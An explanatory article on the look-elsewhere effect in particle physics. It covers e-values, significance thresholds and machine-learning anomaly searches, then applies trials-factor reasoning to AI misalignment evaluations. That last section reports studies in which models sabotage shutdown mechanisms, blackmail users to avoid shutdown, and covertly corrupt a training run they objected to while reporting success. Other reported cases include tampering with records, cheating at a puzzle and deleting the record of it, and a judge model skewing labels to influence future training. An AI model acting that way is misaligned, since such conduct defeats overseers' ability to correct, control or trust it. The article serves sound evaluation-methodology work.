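E-values are an alternative to p-values that allow researchers to look at the data as often as they like. An e-value is a number that cannot be negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null hypothesis. Since the average is at most 1, an e-value of 20 or more can occur by chance no more than once in 20 times. In general,

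$$P(E \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

The simplest example is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under a specific signal hypothesis divided by their probability under the null hypothesis. Grosso and colleagues explain it as the capital of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler is unlikely ever to become rich. With each independent batch of data, the gambler bets everything again, and the capital is multiplied by the new likelihood ratio. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that the capital *ever* reaches 20 is still at most 5%, so checking after every batch requires no correction.

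Searching many masses does carry a penalty, but the physicist pays it before seeing the data. The largest e-value in a scan is not itself an e-value, because its average under the null hypothesis can exceed 1. A weighted average is one, provided that the physicist chose the weights in advance and they add up to 1:

$$E = \sum_i w_i E_i.$$

Suppose there are 100 well-separated masses, and the data give an e-value of 100,000 at one of them and about 1 at the rest. With equal weights, the average is about 1,000, a factor of 100 lower than the e-value at the one mass. A physicist who expected the particle at one of ten particular masses could have given those ten half the total weight. The average would then be about 5,000 if the signal was at one of them, but only about 560 if it was elsewhere. The weighted average is a valid e-value even if the results at different masses are correlated.

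The weights make explicit what the physicist counts as "elsewhere". For an equally weighted continuous range, the penalty for searching is roughly the range divided by the width of the peak, much like the trials factor in Bayer and Seljak's method.

However, e-values are conservative. A 5σ excess at a mass chosen in advance gives a likelihood ratio of at most about 270,000, which the general guarantee converts to a p-value of 1 in 270,000, or 4.5σ. Physicists could recover some of the lost significance by simulating the e-value's distribution under the null hypothesis. Good e-values are also difficult to construct when the background is uncertain or the search does not target a particular signal. Grosso and colleagues see little reason to replace p-values for a fixed dataset and suggest e-values mainly for monitoring data as they arrive or combining results from successive runs.

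### When no correction is needed

A result needs no look-elsewhere correction if the physicist tested only one place and chose it before seeing the data. Lyons gives the example of an experiment that measures only the muon's magnetic moment and compares it with the Standard Model's prediction. Another is the search for top quarks produced singly rather than in pairs. The top quark's mass was already known, so there was no range of masses to scan.

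Exclusion limits don't need the correction either, even when physicists set them at hundreds of masses. To exclude a particle at some mass, they test the hypothesis that it exists there at a given production rate, and reject that hypothesis at 95% confidence if the data contain too few events. An exclusion is false only if the rejected hypothesis is true. A particle has only one mass, so at most one of the hypotheses can be true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5% however many other masses they test.

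In a discovery search, by contrast, the background-only hypothesis can be true at every mass at once, so each mass tested is another chance to reject it wrongly. Exclusions would need a correction for the same reason if several of the excluded particles could exist together.

#### Does comparing two definite hypotheses avoid the problem?

*Binary Hypothesis Testing*, from August 2026, claims that a test between two fully specified hypotheses is "robust against the look-elsewhere effect". Its main example is the ordering of the neutrino masses. Two of the three masses are close together, and physicists want to know whether the third is heavier or lighter. Testing these two possibilities against each other doesn't involve scanning for a peak.

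The paper's own comparison of three procedures shows that the p-value is correct when the physicist searches the real data and the simulations in the same way, regardless of the number of hypotheses. The physicist can test one fixed location in both or scan the whole range in both. The p-value is too small only if the physicist scans the whole range in the real data but compares the best peak with simulations of a single location.

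Scanning both avoids a *further* correction because the simulated distribution already includes the effect of the scan. Even with this consistent procedure, the global p-value in one of the paper's simulated spectra was 0.077, about 16 times the local one.

A physicist could also scan a spectrum, find a bump at 126 GeV, and then compare two definite hypotheses, background alone and background plus a particle at 126 GeV. This test is binary, but it needs the same correction as any other scan because the physicist used the data to choose one of the hypotheses. The claim is therefore right only when both hypotheses were fixed beforehand, as with the neutrino masses.

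A high significance against the null hypothesis does not necessarily favour the alternative. Lyons describes a counting experiment in which the null hypothesis predicts 10 events and the alternative predicts 100. If the experiment finds 31, the null hypothesis is rejected at 5.3σ, yet 31 events are about 100 million times more probable under the null hypothesis than under the alternative. Both hypotheses are probably wrong, and a look-elsewhere correction would not have shown this.

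### Should 5σ be local or global?

Particle physicists normally apply the 5σ threshold to the local significance. The main argument for this is that the threshold already includes a large allowance for searching. Rosenfeld arrived at a figure near 5σ by counting bumps across the whole field, so applying 5σ to an already corrected result could penalise the same search twice. The local significance also does not depend on where the analyst chose to end the mass range. Cowan doubts that 5σ is needed after a reasonable correction, which also counts against a stricter threshold.

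Grosso and colleagues would apply 5σ to the global significance of each analysis. Unlike in 1968, physicists can now calculate the trials factor for a single search, so they can reserve the 5σ margin for the searches they still cannot count. A uniform local threshold is also uneven, because it requires the same 5σ from an experiment that measures one number as from a scan with a trials factor of several hundred. Under the proposal, the single measurement would still need 5σ locally, while a search with a trials factor of 12 would need about 5.5σ and one with a factor of 100 about 5.8σ.

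Chekanov and Weik also want a global threshold of 5σ, but would count all the distributions that physicists examine. They estimate that this requires over 7σ locally for more than 28 distributions. They got that number by extending a fitted curve beyond 6σ, the limit of their simulations. If the trials factor stayed at its 5σ value, the requirement for 28 distributions would be nearer 6.6σ. They would require only 5σ locally if a theory had predicted the mass and other properties of the signal.

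Of these proposals, the one from Grosso and colleagues seems the most workable, because it corrects for what a single team can document. The broader count better reflects the chance of a false alarm at the laboratory, but nobody agrees on how many distributions to include or how strongly they are correlated.

Lyons had earlier suggested giving up a single threshold. In 2013, to start a discussion, he proposed about 3σ for the production of single top quarks, 5σ for the Higgs boson, 7σ for supersymmetry (a theory that predicts many new particles) and more than 8σ for neutrinos travelling faster than light. These levels reflect how surprising each result would be and how likely the experiment is to have missed an error, as well as the size of the search. He also raised the option of publishing p-values without declaring a discovery at any particular level, which would make the difference between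 4.9σ and 5.0σ less important.

In their 2026 review, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons keep some of this flexibility. They recommend 5σ globally for discoveries beyond the Standard Model but only 3.5σ for confirming a process the Standard Model already predicts, such as Higgs boson pair production.

Their most basic recommendation, which does not depend on any threshold, is that every paper claiming a discovery should give both the local and global p-values and define its "elsewhere" by stating which parameters, ranges and channels the physicists scanned, and why. Lyons had already argued in 2013 that physicists should settle this definition before the analysis begins. Readers can then adjust the result if they want to count more searches. For example, if a paper reports a global p-value of 10⁻⁶ for one mass range, a reader who thinks 50 similar searches should be counted can multiply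 by 50 and get 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 3.9σ. Without knowing what the 10⁻⁶ already covers, the reader could easily count some places twice and miss others.

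## What happens when a machine-learning model decides where to look?

In the searches described so far, physicists chose the mass range, the final states and the shape of the bump, so they could list the places they had searched, even if they disagreed about how many to count. In a signal-agnostic search, they choose only the features that describe each event, then train a flexible model on the observed data to find where the data differ from the expected background. The model finds the location and shape of an anomaly in a single pass, so nobody can list the places it searched.

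### How a classifier finds an anomaly

One common method, called classification without labels, compares two samples. The first is the real data from a mass window where a signal might be. The second is a background template, a set of events that represents what the window would contain if there were no new particle. Physicists train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. For an event with features $x$, an ideal classifier would recover the ratio

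$$R(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{background}}(x)},$$

which is largest where signal events cluster. The physicists then set a threshold that, for example, 1% of the template events pass, and test whether more of the real events pass it than expected.

If there is no signal, the ideal ratio is 1 everywhere. But in a finite sample, some regions contain a few more real events than template events by chance, and a flexible classifier gives those regions high scores. If the physicists count the same events they used for training, they will find an excess even in pure background.

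A classifier can fit fluctuations of any shape, in many features at once, whereas a fixed bump template tests one mass at a time and can fit only fluctuations of roughly its own shape.

Grosso and colleagues treat this as a difference of degree. If physicists specify the signal completely, they have nothing left to fit, and if they scan over mass, they fit only the signal's location. The New Physics Learning Machine, which *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) compares with several alternatives, is at the other extreme. It uses the data to select the entire signal hypothesis from a large family of models. If physicists train a classifier on simulated signals and fix it before looking at the data, they need only the usual correction for the mass scan, so machine learning does not cause the problem by itself.

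### Why the trials factor is implicit

For a bump template, the trials factor depends on the template's width relative to the range of the scan. For a flexible model, it depends on the model's resolution, or how finely the model can distinguish one region of the data from another. A model with finer resolution can fit more independent fluctuations, so its trials factor is larger, sometimes much larger, than that of a coarser model on the same data.

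Physicists can set the resolution of some models directly. Kernel methods, for instance, build their fit from smooth functions of a chosen width. A neural network has no single setting for resolution, which depends on the architecture, the length of training and any restrictions on the weights. Physicists also don't know which resolution is best, because they don't know how localised the signal is. A finer resolution can help the model pick up a narrow signal, but it also makes the model fit more noise.

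### Selective inference in other fields

Statisticians call this kind of problem selective inference, or post-selection inference. It arises whenever researchers use the same data to choose what to test and to test it. Choosing the tallest bump in a histogram is a simple case. Grosso and colleagues describe other cases from outside physics.

In 1983, the statistician D. A. Freedman studied regressions in which none of the input variables was related to the outcome. If an analyst keeps the variables that look promising in a first fit and then refits using only those, some will appear statistically significant. For example, suppose the analyst starts with 100 such variables and keeps the 25 or so with p-values below 0.25. About five of the 100 will have p-values below 0.05, and the analyst will keep all of them. If refitting barely changes the p-values, about 20% of the remaining variables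 will look significant instead of 5%.

In clinical trials, a treatment with no overall benefit may seem to work in one subgroup of patients. If a useless treatment is tested in 20 independent subgroups, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. In brain imaging, researchers may use a scan to find the most active region, then use the same scan to test how active it is. Neuroscientists call this "double dipping" or circular analysis.

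Physicists can deal with the problem in three main ways. They can include the selection in the null distribution, limit what the model can select, or use separate data for the selection and the test.

### Rerunning the whole search on null datasets

The most direct remedy is to repeat the entire analysis, including the training, on many datasets that contain no signal. Physicists then calculate the global p-value from these datasets as they would for a mass scan, without needing to know how many places the model searched.

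Null datasets can come from three sources:

- **Pseudo-experiments:** Physicists generate them from a model of the background, so the p-value is only as reliable as that model.
- **Permutation:** Physicists shuffle the labels "data" and "template" among the real events and retrain the classifier. This requires no simulation and gives exact p-values if the labels are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. They aren't if the template comes from an imperfect simulation, because the two samples would then differ even without a new particle.
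- **Bootstrap:** Physicists draw events at random from the observed data, with replacement. If the data contain a signal, the new datasets will contain it too. To avoid this, physicists often fit a background-only model to the data and draw from that instead.

The drawback is that retraining takes a lot of computing. The Gross–Vitells extrapolation doesn't work for most test statistics that a model learns, so physicists must simulate the extreme tail directly. At 5σ, they need about ten million pseudo-experiments and must retrain the model for each one.

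If each retraining took one minute, ten million retrainings would take 19 years on a single processor, and only about three of the null datasets would be expected to reach 5σ. Measuring a p-value near 3σ to within 10% is much more practical because it would take about 74,000 retrainings, or 51 days on one processor, and many processors could share the work.

### Restricting the model

Physicists can also make the model less flexible, so that it fits fewer fluctuations. They can limit the size of a neural network's weights to make its output smoother, or stop training the network before it starts to fit fine detail. With kernels, they can use only a few, each covering one region of the data.

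Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025), in *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection*, tested early stopping on simulated data. They set some events aside, stopped training once the network's performance on those events had not improved for ten rounds, and restored the best earlier version. When they trained and tested on the same data, this made the p-values more accurate but still not correct.

It did not work as well for boosted decision trees, which sort events into groups and score each group by the share of real data among its training events. Even if the groups were random, these scores would reflect chance fluctuations in the training data. Stopping training early limits the number of trees but doesn't remove this effect.

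Early stopping also made the neural network worse at finding real signals. The network sometimes began to recognise a signal only around the 40th round of training, but early stopping usually restored a version from the first ten rounds. More generally, any restriction can hide signals finer than the model's resolution.

### Separating the search from the test

The oldest remedy is to split the data, training the model on one part and testing it on the other. Any fluctuations the model fits in the first part do no harm, because they will recur in the second only by chance. Hein and colleagues confirmed that a 50/50 split gave correct p-values for every classifier they tried.

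Splitting the data leaves less for both training and testing. To reduce the loss, physicists often use k-folding. With five folds, they divide the data into five equal parts, train a model on four of them and use it to select events from the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once, then add up the selected events and calculate one p-value. They never apply a model to events it was trained on, yet the final test uses the whole dataset.

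The p-value can still be too small, because the folds are not independent. Suppose there are two folds, and both contain part of a large chance excess in one region. The model trained on the first fold selects that region in the second, and the model trained on the second selects it in the first. The combined count therefore includes the whole excess, much as if there had been no split. A smaller excess is more likely to be visible in only one fold, so it distorts the p-value less.

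With more folds, the training sets also overlap. With five folds, any two models share 75% of their training data, and with ten they share 89%. Hein and colleagues compared two, five and ten folds and found that the bias grew with the number of folds. In their simplest example, early stopping removed the bias for neural networks but not for decision trees.

### Calibration and power

A search is calibrated if its p-values are correct under the null hypothesis, so that background alone gives a p-value of 0.01 or less in 1% of datasets. Its power is the probability that it detects a real signal. A search needs both, because a random number between 0 and 1 would be a perfectly calibrated p-value but useless for finding a particle.

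Hein and colleagues measured both properties on a standard set of simulated collisions. Each sample had 120,000 events with four features each, and the signal was a particle with a mass of 3.5 teraelectronvolts (TeV), or 3,500 GeV.

| Use of the data | Training data per model | Data tested | p-values with background only | Classifier's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data for both | 100% | 100% | Much too small | Highest |
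| Split in half | 50% | 50% | Correct | Lowest |
| Five folds | 80% | 100% | Correct or somewhat too small | Intermediate |

If physicists split a dataset in half, a signal that would reach 5σ in the full dataset at a known location reaches only about 3.5σ in one half, which makes the p-value about 700 times larger. Even if the other half identified the location perfectly, the split would weaken the result as much as a trials factor of 700. A split is therefore a poor choice for a search with a smaller trials factor, if calculating that factor is practical. For a very flexible model, the trials factor may be much larger than 700.

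Even when physicists split the data, a search loses power if they add many regions that could never contain a signal. The test on the second half remains calibrated, but the first half is more likely to direct them to a fluctuation instead of the signal.

Grosso and colleagues prefer rerunning the search on null datasets whenever computing resources allow, because this gives correct p-values and uses all the data for both training and testing. Hein and colleagues consider k-folding a good compromise. They could not fully compare the two approaches because, for two of their three classifiers, the uncorrected p-values from testing on the training data were sometimes so small that the computer returned zero. Nobody has yet established how much power k-folding loses compared with full calibration, or how large its bias is near 5σ. For now, k-folding is better suited to screening for anomalies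 than to claiming a discovery.

### Trying several models on the same data

Physicists often train several models with different architectures, features or settings. Reporting only the most significant result is another form of searching, even if each model's p-value is correct. The Bonferroni correction is valid here, but it can be much too strict because models trained on the same events tend to find the same fluctuations.

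Joint calibration accounts for the overlap between models. Physicists run every model on each null dataset and convert each result to that model's own p-value. They then correct the smallest p-value, as CMS does for the many distributions in its general search, MUSiC. If ten models nearly always agree, the extra trials factor is close to one, but if they behave independently, it approaches ten for small p-values. The same calibration must include any scan over mass.

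Using several models can be worth the trials penalty. In *Multiple testing for signal-agnostic searches of new physics with machine learning*, Grosso and Letizia (2024) combined versions of the New Physics Learning Machine that had different settings. The combination generally performed about as well as the best single version, which physicists would not know in advance. It was also more evenly sensitive to different kinds of anomaly.

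Physicists can also choose a model using data that they leave out of the final test. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025) describes a method that trains three networks and keeps the one that selects the most jets in the signal region of a validation set. This choice favours networks that have found a fluctuation, but it doesn't bias the final test, which uses different events.

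### What anomaly searches at the LHC have found

CMS and ATLAS have both used these methods to look for a heavy particle that produces two jets. In *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions*, the CMS Collaboration (2024) searched masses from 1.8 to 6 TeV with five methods and found no significant excess. One method was an autoencoder, a network that compresses the description of a jet and then tries to reconstruct it. CMS trained it on ordinary jets from a separate control region, so that it would reconstruct unusual jets poorly. Because the autoencoder was not trained on the data being searched, it could not adapt to fluctuations in that data.

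CMS also checked the technique on real data by using it to rediscover the top quark without labelled examples, as Vami (2026) reports in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*.

In *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2025) applied classification without labels to data from 2015 to 2018. It searched seven overlapping mass windows between 2.6 and 5.0 TeV, with three sets of jet features and two ways of making the background template. In each case, it trained ten classifiers from different random starting points, used five-fold cross-validation, and kept either the top 10% or the top 2% of events. It then looked for an excess in the mass distribution of the selected events.

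To test the power of the search, ATLAS added simulated signals that would have reached 3σ using the mass distribution alone under ideal conditions. The full analysis gave more than 3σ for most of them. To check the calibration, ATLAS ran the analysis on ten specially constructed test datasets and corrected the significances by up to 0.5σ. Ten datasets are enough to estimate an average bias, but far too few to measure how often background would reach 3σ or 5σ.

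The largest excess had a local significance of 1.26σ, too low for a discovery even before a look-elsewhere correction. The lowest window had a 2.98σ deficit, but a new particle should produce an excess.

The seven windows, three feature sets, two templates and two selections gave 84 results. If they had been independent, the chance of none exceeding 1.26σ would have been about 1 in 10,000. But the 12 results in each window used the same data, and neighbouring windows shared half their mass range. With seven independent results, the chance would have been 46%. ATLAS also let its calibration lower a significance but never raise it. The 84 results therefore gave far fewer than 84 separate chances of a false alarm.

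## What is being scanned when researchers look for misaligned behaviour in AI?

Researchers who test AI language models for dangerous behaviour also search in many places for a striking result. They place a model in an invented situation, let it act, and check whether it lies, sabotages its work or resists shutdown. If it behaves well, they can change the situation and try again. Physicists know which range of masses they have scanned, but the situations a researcher could write have no natural limit.

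Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that the people responsible for a model would not approve of, such as deceiving a user or disabling a monitoring tool. Researchers usually want to measure a model's propensity for it, meaning how readily the model behaves that way without being told to, rather than whether it can.

People disagree about what counts as misaligned behaviour. *Petri* (2025), which introduces an auditing tool from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls the definition "inherently subjective". Anthropic generally considers it inappropriate for current models to report an organisation's wrongdoing to outsiders. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tests for the opposite failure, in which an agent protects its company by covering up a crime. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues prefer "unsanctioned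 behaviour", because "misaligned" implies that the model's values differ from people's, and the behaviour may have another explanation.

### What a study can vary

| Choice | What can change |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The model's job, the people involved, what is at stake, and the tools and files available |
| Prompt wording | The phrasing, order and prominence of the same facts |
| System instructions | Standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation, such as a goal or permission to act alone |
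| Model | The developer, the version, and whether the model reasons in writing before it answers |
| Sampling settings | For example the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is |
| Number of samples | How many times the researcher runs the same prompt |
| Behaviour counted | Deception, sabotage, blackmail, whistleblowing and so on |
| Judge | Whether a person or another AI model assesses the transcripts, and with what instructions |
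| Threshold | How severe or how frequent the behaviour must be to count as a finding |

The number of samples matters because a model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. At that rate, a researcher who ran the experiment ten times would have a 48% chance of seeing no sabotage.

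Suppose a researcher writes ten scenarios, each in five wordings and with four sets of system instructions, and runs them on ten models at three temperatures. That makes 6,000 set-ups. Checking each for ten behaviours at three thresholds gives 180,000 possible results, even with a single judge. Real studies can have far more. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of their scenarios, with two to eight settings each, which allows about 7.4 million versions of a single scenario.

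The effective number of independent chances of a false alarm is smaller than 180,000, because the three thresholds apply to the same transcripts and two wordings of one scenario will often produce the same behaviour. A mass scan also has fewer independent chances than tests, but here researchers have no known template width from which to estimate the reduction.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, write that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", too many for one research team to explore. Researchers have searched the space of possible scenarios mainly by tuning scenarios by hand, inviting the public to submit examples, and using AI models as auditors.

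### Scenarios tuned by hand

In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues reported that models from several developers would take harmful actions in simulated companies. In some scenarios, a model blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Others involved corporate espionage and murder. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the Lynch paper lists the changes the researchers made to their scenarios to draw out such behaviour. Readers can learn from such a list how a scenario reached its final form, but to calculate a trials factor they would also need to know how many versions the researchers ran and what each one produced.

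*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), shows more fully how this kind of search works. The researchers thought of situations in which an AI agent could do harm, wrote them up as simulated deployments, ran them and read the transcripts. They presented the clearest failures as case studies. For three of the scenarios, they then ran a fixed version 20 times on each of 12 or 13 models to estimate how often the behaviour occurred.

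In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment because it believes the training will remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. The project lead has overruled it, restricted its posting rights and queued the job with safety checks disabled. The job will load any file in a certain folder without verifying it. The researchers could have written each of these details differently. In the published case study, Gemini placed a file of zeros in that folder, so the training had none of its intended effect, and then reported that the run had succeeded.

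Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of its 20 runs and openly interfered in another eight. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered once, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs. The researchers developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that the rates for other models may be lower partly because they did not find the version most likely to work on those models. With only 20 runs per model, a model that never secretly interfered could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

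Another scenario shows how much one revision can change a result. Claude Opus 4.5 plays an assistant at an AI company that is about to publish a misleading safety claim. In the case study, Opus 4.5 coached an employee to raise the issue with outsiders. Earlier versions, which had a more active human go-between, led the model to disclose information externally more often. In the final version, it did so in none of its 20 runs. That count also depends on the definition of a hit, which excluded cases where a person sent the information with the model's help. The researchers had no reliable automated judge for coaching.

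In a financial fraud scenario, the researchers considered failures in two directions. GPT-5.5 tampered with records to protect a dishonest founder in 13 of 20 runs, but in another run it leaked information from his laptop to warn investors. A study that counts both obedience and resistance as misaligned has two ways to produce a finding, like a physics search that counts deficits as well as excesses.

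Lynch and colleagues published all 760 transcripts behind the rates for these three scenarios. They do not say how many scenarios they wrote, how many versions they tried or how many earlier runs showed nothing of interest.

### A public bounty

In August 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research offered prizes for examples of AI agents misbehaving. It received 295 submissions in five weeks and chose nine winners, with prizes totalling $3,750. Each submission contained a prompt and a packaged computer environment. Palisade ran an agent based on o3 in that environment, used an AI judge to look for misalignment in the logs, and then reviewed the examples by hand.

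The top prize went to an entry that used the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight discs. The agent had instructions in its prompt to work out the moves without writing a program, but it wrote one anyway and used it to generate all 255 moves. When the game detected this and created a file to record the cheating, the agent tried to delete the file.

The 3% of submissions that won (nine of 295) does not measure how often agents misbehave. Palisade judged submissions on eight criteria that included novelty, a clear threat and "viral potential", so it could reject an entry in which the agent misbehaved in a familiar or dull way. Entrants could also refine a prompt until it worked before submitting it. Palisade does not report how many attempts they made, but ten per submission would make 2,950. Two of the winners used the same number-guessing task, one with o3 and one with GPT-5, so the nine are not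 entirely separate discoveries.

Turtayev and colleagues did not try variations of the winning prompts or report how often the behaviour would recur. But Palisade published the dataset of submissions, so other researchers can do both. The dataset is more useful than a list of winners, although it omits the attempts that entrants never submitted.

### AI models as auditors

Anthropic's Petri tool automates much of the search. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed instruction. An AI model called the auditor turns it into a conversation by playing the other characters and inventing the tools and files. The model being tested, called the target, responds. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user and self-preservation.

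For the October 2025 release, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 target models. Five models served as both auditors and judges, in every combination, so each target produced 555 transcripts and each transcript received five sets of scores. Across all targets, that makes 7,770 transcripts and, with 36 dimensions in each set, roughly 1.4 million individual scores.

The auditor also searches within each conversation. If the target refuses a request, the auditor can rewind to an earlier point and try a different approach. Anthropic revised the auditor's instructions to encourage it to do this sooner. One transcript can therefore contain several attempts, and Anthropic does not report how many attempts auditors abandoned. The results also depend on the auditor. With an earlier version of the instructions, o4-mini drew out much more misaligned behaviour than the other auditors did.

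Many seed instructions do not try to elicit a given behaviour, so the behaviour's average score is a poor measure of how common it is. Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models. Bowman and colleagues give the same advice about an earlier auditing agent, which they ran on a "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 seed prompts. Comparing models this way is fairer than using a scenario tuned against a single model, because every model is tested on the same list.

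Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181. With two auditors and three judges, this gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores for each target model. Anthropic says its researchers brainstorm ideas, draft seed instructions, filter out unpromising ones and revise the rest after reading transcripts. They sometimes test drafts on older models that misbehave more readily. Anthropic does not say how many drafts they discarded.

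The same update shows that where a detail appears can affect the result. To make the scenarios more realistic, the researchers moved opportunities for misbehaviour later in the conversation and surrounded them with mundane material. Several models then took less unprompted initiative, probably because some missed or ignored the opportunities.

In May 2026, Anthropic released Petri 3.0 and handed its development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). According to Anthropic, an add-on called Dish can test a model with its real system instructions and the software it is used with. Researchers then have fewer details to invent, but they still have to choose the situations.

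The three approaches left different parts of the search uncounted:

| Search | Prompts reported | Runs reported | Behaviours checked | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch and colleagues, 2026 | 3 scenarios with 20 runs per model | 760 | A defined outcome for each scenario | Other scenarios and versions, discarded runs |
| Misalignment Bounty | 295 submissions | No total given | Any misbehaviour, judged on eight criteria | Attempts before submission |
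| Petri, 2025 | 111 seed instructions | 555 per model | 36 dimensions | Discarded seed instructions, abandoned attempts within conversations |
| Petri 2.0, 2026 | 181 seed instructions | 362 per model | 12 main dimensions, with others in an appendix | Discarded seed instructions, abandoned attempts within conversations |

The CDF physicists could correct for 399 final states because they had a complete list of them. A reader of these AI studies can count the places searched in the final test, but not those the researchers tried before it.

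### An illustration with 200 prompts

In an invented example where the complete list is known, a researcher writes 200 independent prompts and samples a model 100 times on each. The model never misbehaves, but the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers. About 100 of the 20,000 answers will be false flags, or one for every two prompts on average.

The false flags will not be spread evenly. The probability that a given prompt receives at least $k$ of them is

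$$p = \sum_{j=k}^{100}\binom{100}{j}\,0.005^{\,j}\;0.995^{\,100-j},$$

and the probability that at least one of the 200 prompts does is $1-(1-p)^{200}$, the Šidák formula from particle physics.

| Flags required | One given prompt | At least one of 200 prompts | Trials factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 94% | 67 |
| 4 | 0.17% | 28% | 170 |
| 5 | 0.016% | 3% | 197 |

Three flags on a single prompt chosen in advance would be fairly good evidence of something other than judge error. But in a search of 200 prompts, judge error alone will produce three or more flags on nearly three prompts, on average. A researcher who reported only the worst prompt could claim that the model misbehaves at least 3% of the time, when its true rate is zero.

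Requiring five flags reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 3%, but it also makes real misbehaviour harder to detect. If one prompt caused the model to misbehave 5% of the time, and the judge caught every case, raising the threshold from three flags to five would reduce the chance of detecting it from 92% to 65%.

Checking more behaviours further raises the chance of a false alarm. If the judge looked for 36 behaviours and made independent errors at the same rate for each, there would be 7,200 combinations of prompt and behaviour, and the chance of five flags in at least one of them would be 68%.

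#### When the judge's errors cluster

The calculation assumes the judge is equally likely to make a mistake on every prompt. Suppose instead that it wrongly flags 5% of answers to 20 confusing prompts and none of the answers to the other 180. The average error rate is still 0.5%, but about 11 prompts will receive five or more flags. A stricter threshold based on the average rate would give almost no protection.

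Real judges make such errors. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label 18 transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of attempts. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the error rate was only 3%. These rates are not typical, because the researchers chose transcripts about issues that Claude models often treat as morally important. But they show that a judge's errors can depend heavily on the material and the wording.

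Checks against human raters give a more favourable picture of AI judges on ordinary cases. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, compared an AI judge with human raters on 50 scenarios and found a correlation of 0.84 between their scores. The judge and the humans agreed on whether a response was a pass, a failure or borderline in 70% of cases. This probably understates agreement on typical material, because 30 of the 50 scenarios were borderline by design. But the judge and the humans rarely identified the same specific problems. A study that counts one particular behaviour therefore needs to check the judge on that behaviour as well as on the overall score.

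### How the terms correspond to those in physics

| Particle physics | AI study | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events in a bin | Number of flagged samples from a prompt | Exact if the samples are independent |
| Local and global p-values | Probability for one chosen prompt and for any prompt on the list | Exact if the list is complete and the error rate is known |
| Event selection tuned after seeing the data | Scenario revised after seeing the runs | Close, since both can lead to circular analysis |
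| Mass bin | Prompt | Loose |
| Channel | Behaviour | Loose |
| Background | Judge error and ordinary mistakes | Loose |

Physicists can count upcrossings because masses lie in order along a line, but prompts have no such order. Changing one word in a prompt might not affect a model's behaviour or might change it completely, so researchers cannot treat similar prompts as neighbouring points on a curve. A fixed set of prompts is more like IceCube's list of 110 possible neutrino sources.

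CDF assigned each collision to a single channel, defined by its final state, whereas Petri's judge scores each transcript on every behavioural dimension. Some of these scores, such as "concerning" and "disappointing", are highly correlated. Multiplying a p-value by the number of dimensions can therefore overcorrect, as multiplying by the number of tests does when physicists apply several to one histogram.

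The parallel with physics is weakest for background. Physicists can often estimate background from sidebands. In an AI study, part of it comes from the judge, and researchers can measure that part by giving the judge answers they know to be harmless. The rest comes from models that do something wrong by mistake. One winning entry in the bounty told an agent to stop immediately if it found data containing a certain warning marker. The agent read a file containing the marker and carried on for eight more steps. A judge would be right to flag this as a broken rule, but the agent might have disregarded the instruction or failed to connect it with the file, and researchers cannot tell which from a count of flags.

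## What does a behaviour found after a long search show?

Suppose a researcher tries several hundred set-ups and finds one in which an AI model blackmails a user. The researcher could use this result to support any of four claims: that the model can blackmail a user, that it does so at a certain rate, that it does so for a certain reason, or that it would do so in ordinary use.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Effect of a long search |
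|---|---|---|
| The model can do this | One verified transcript | None |
| It does this at a certain rate | Repeated runs on prompts chosen without regard to the result | The rate on the best prompt is too high |
| It does this for a certain reason | Runs with and without the supposed cause | Removing almost any detail may seem to reduce the behaviour |
| It would do this in ordinary use | Runs on prompts like those that users send | The best prompt may be unlike anything users send |

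Background alone can produce a bump in a physicist's data, but a transcript of a model sending a blackmail email records the behaviour itself. If the null hypothesis is that the model never blackmails anyone, one such transcript disproves it, however many harmless transcripts came before.

But someone has to check that the model did what the transcript seems to show. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues give a well-known example in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. However, a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. The transcript isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the lie was also the researcher's idea.

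### The comparison with ape-language research

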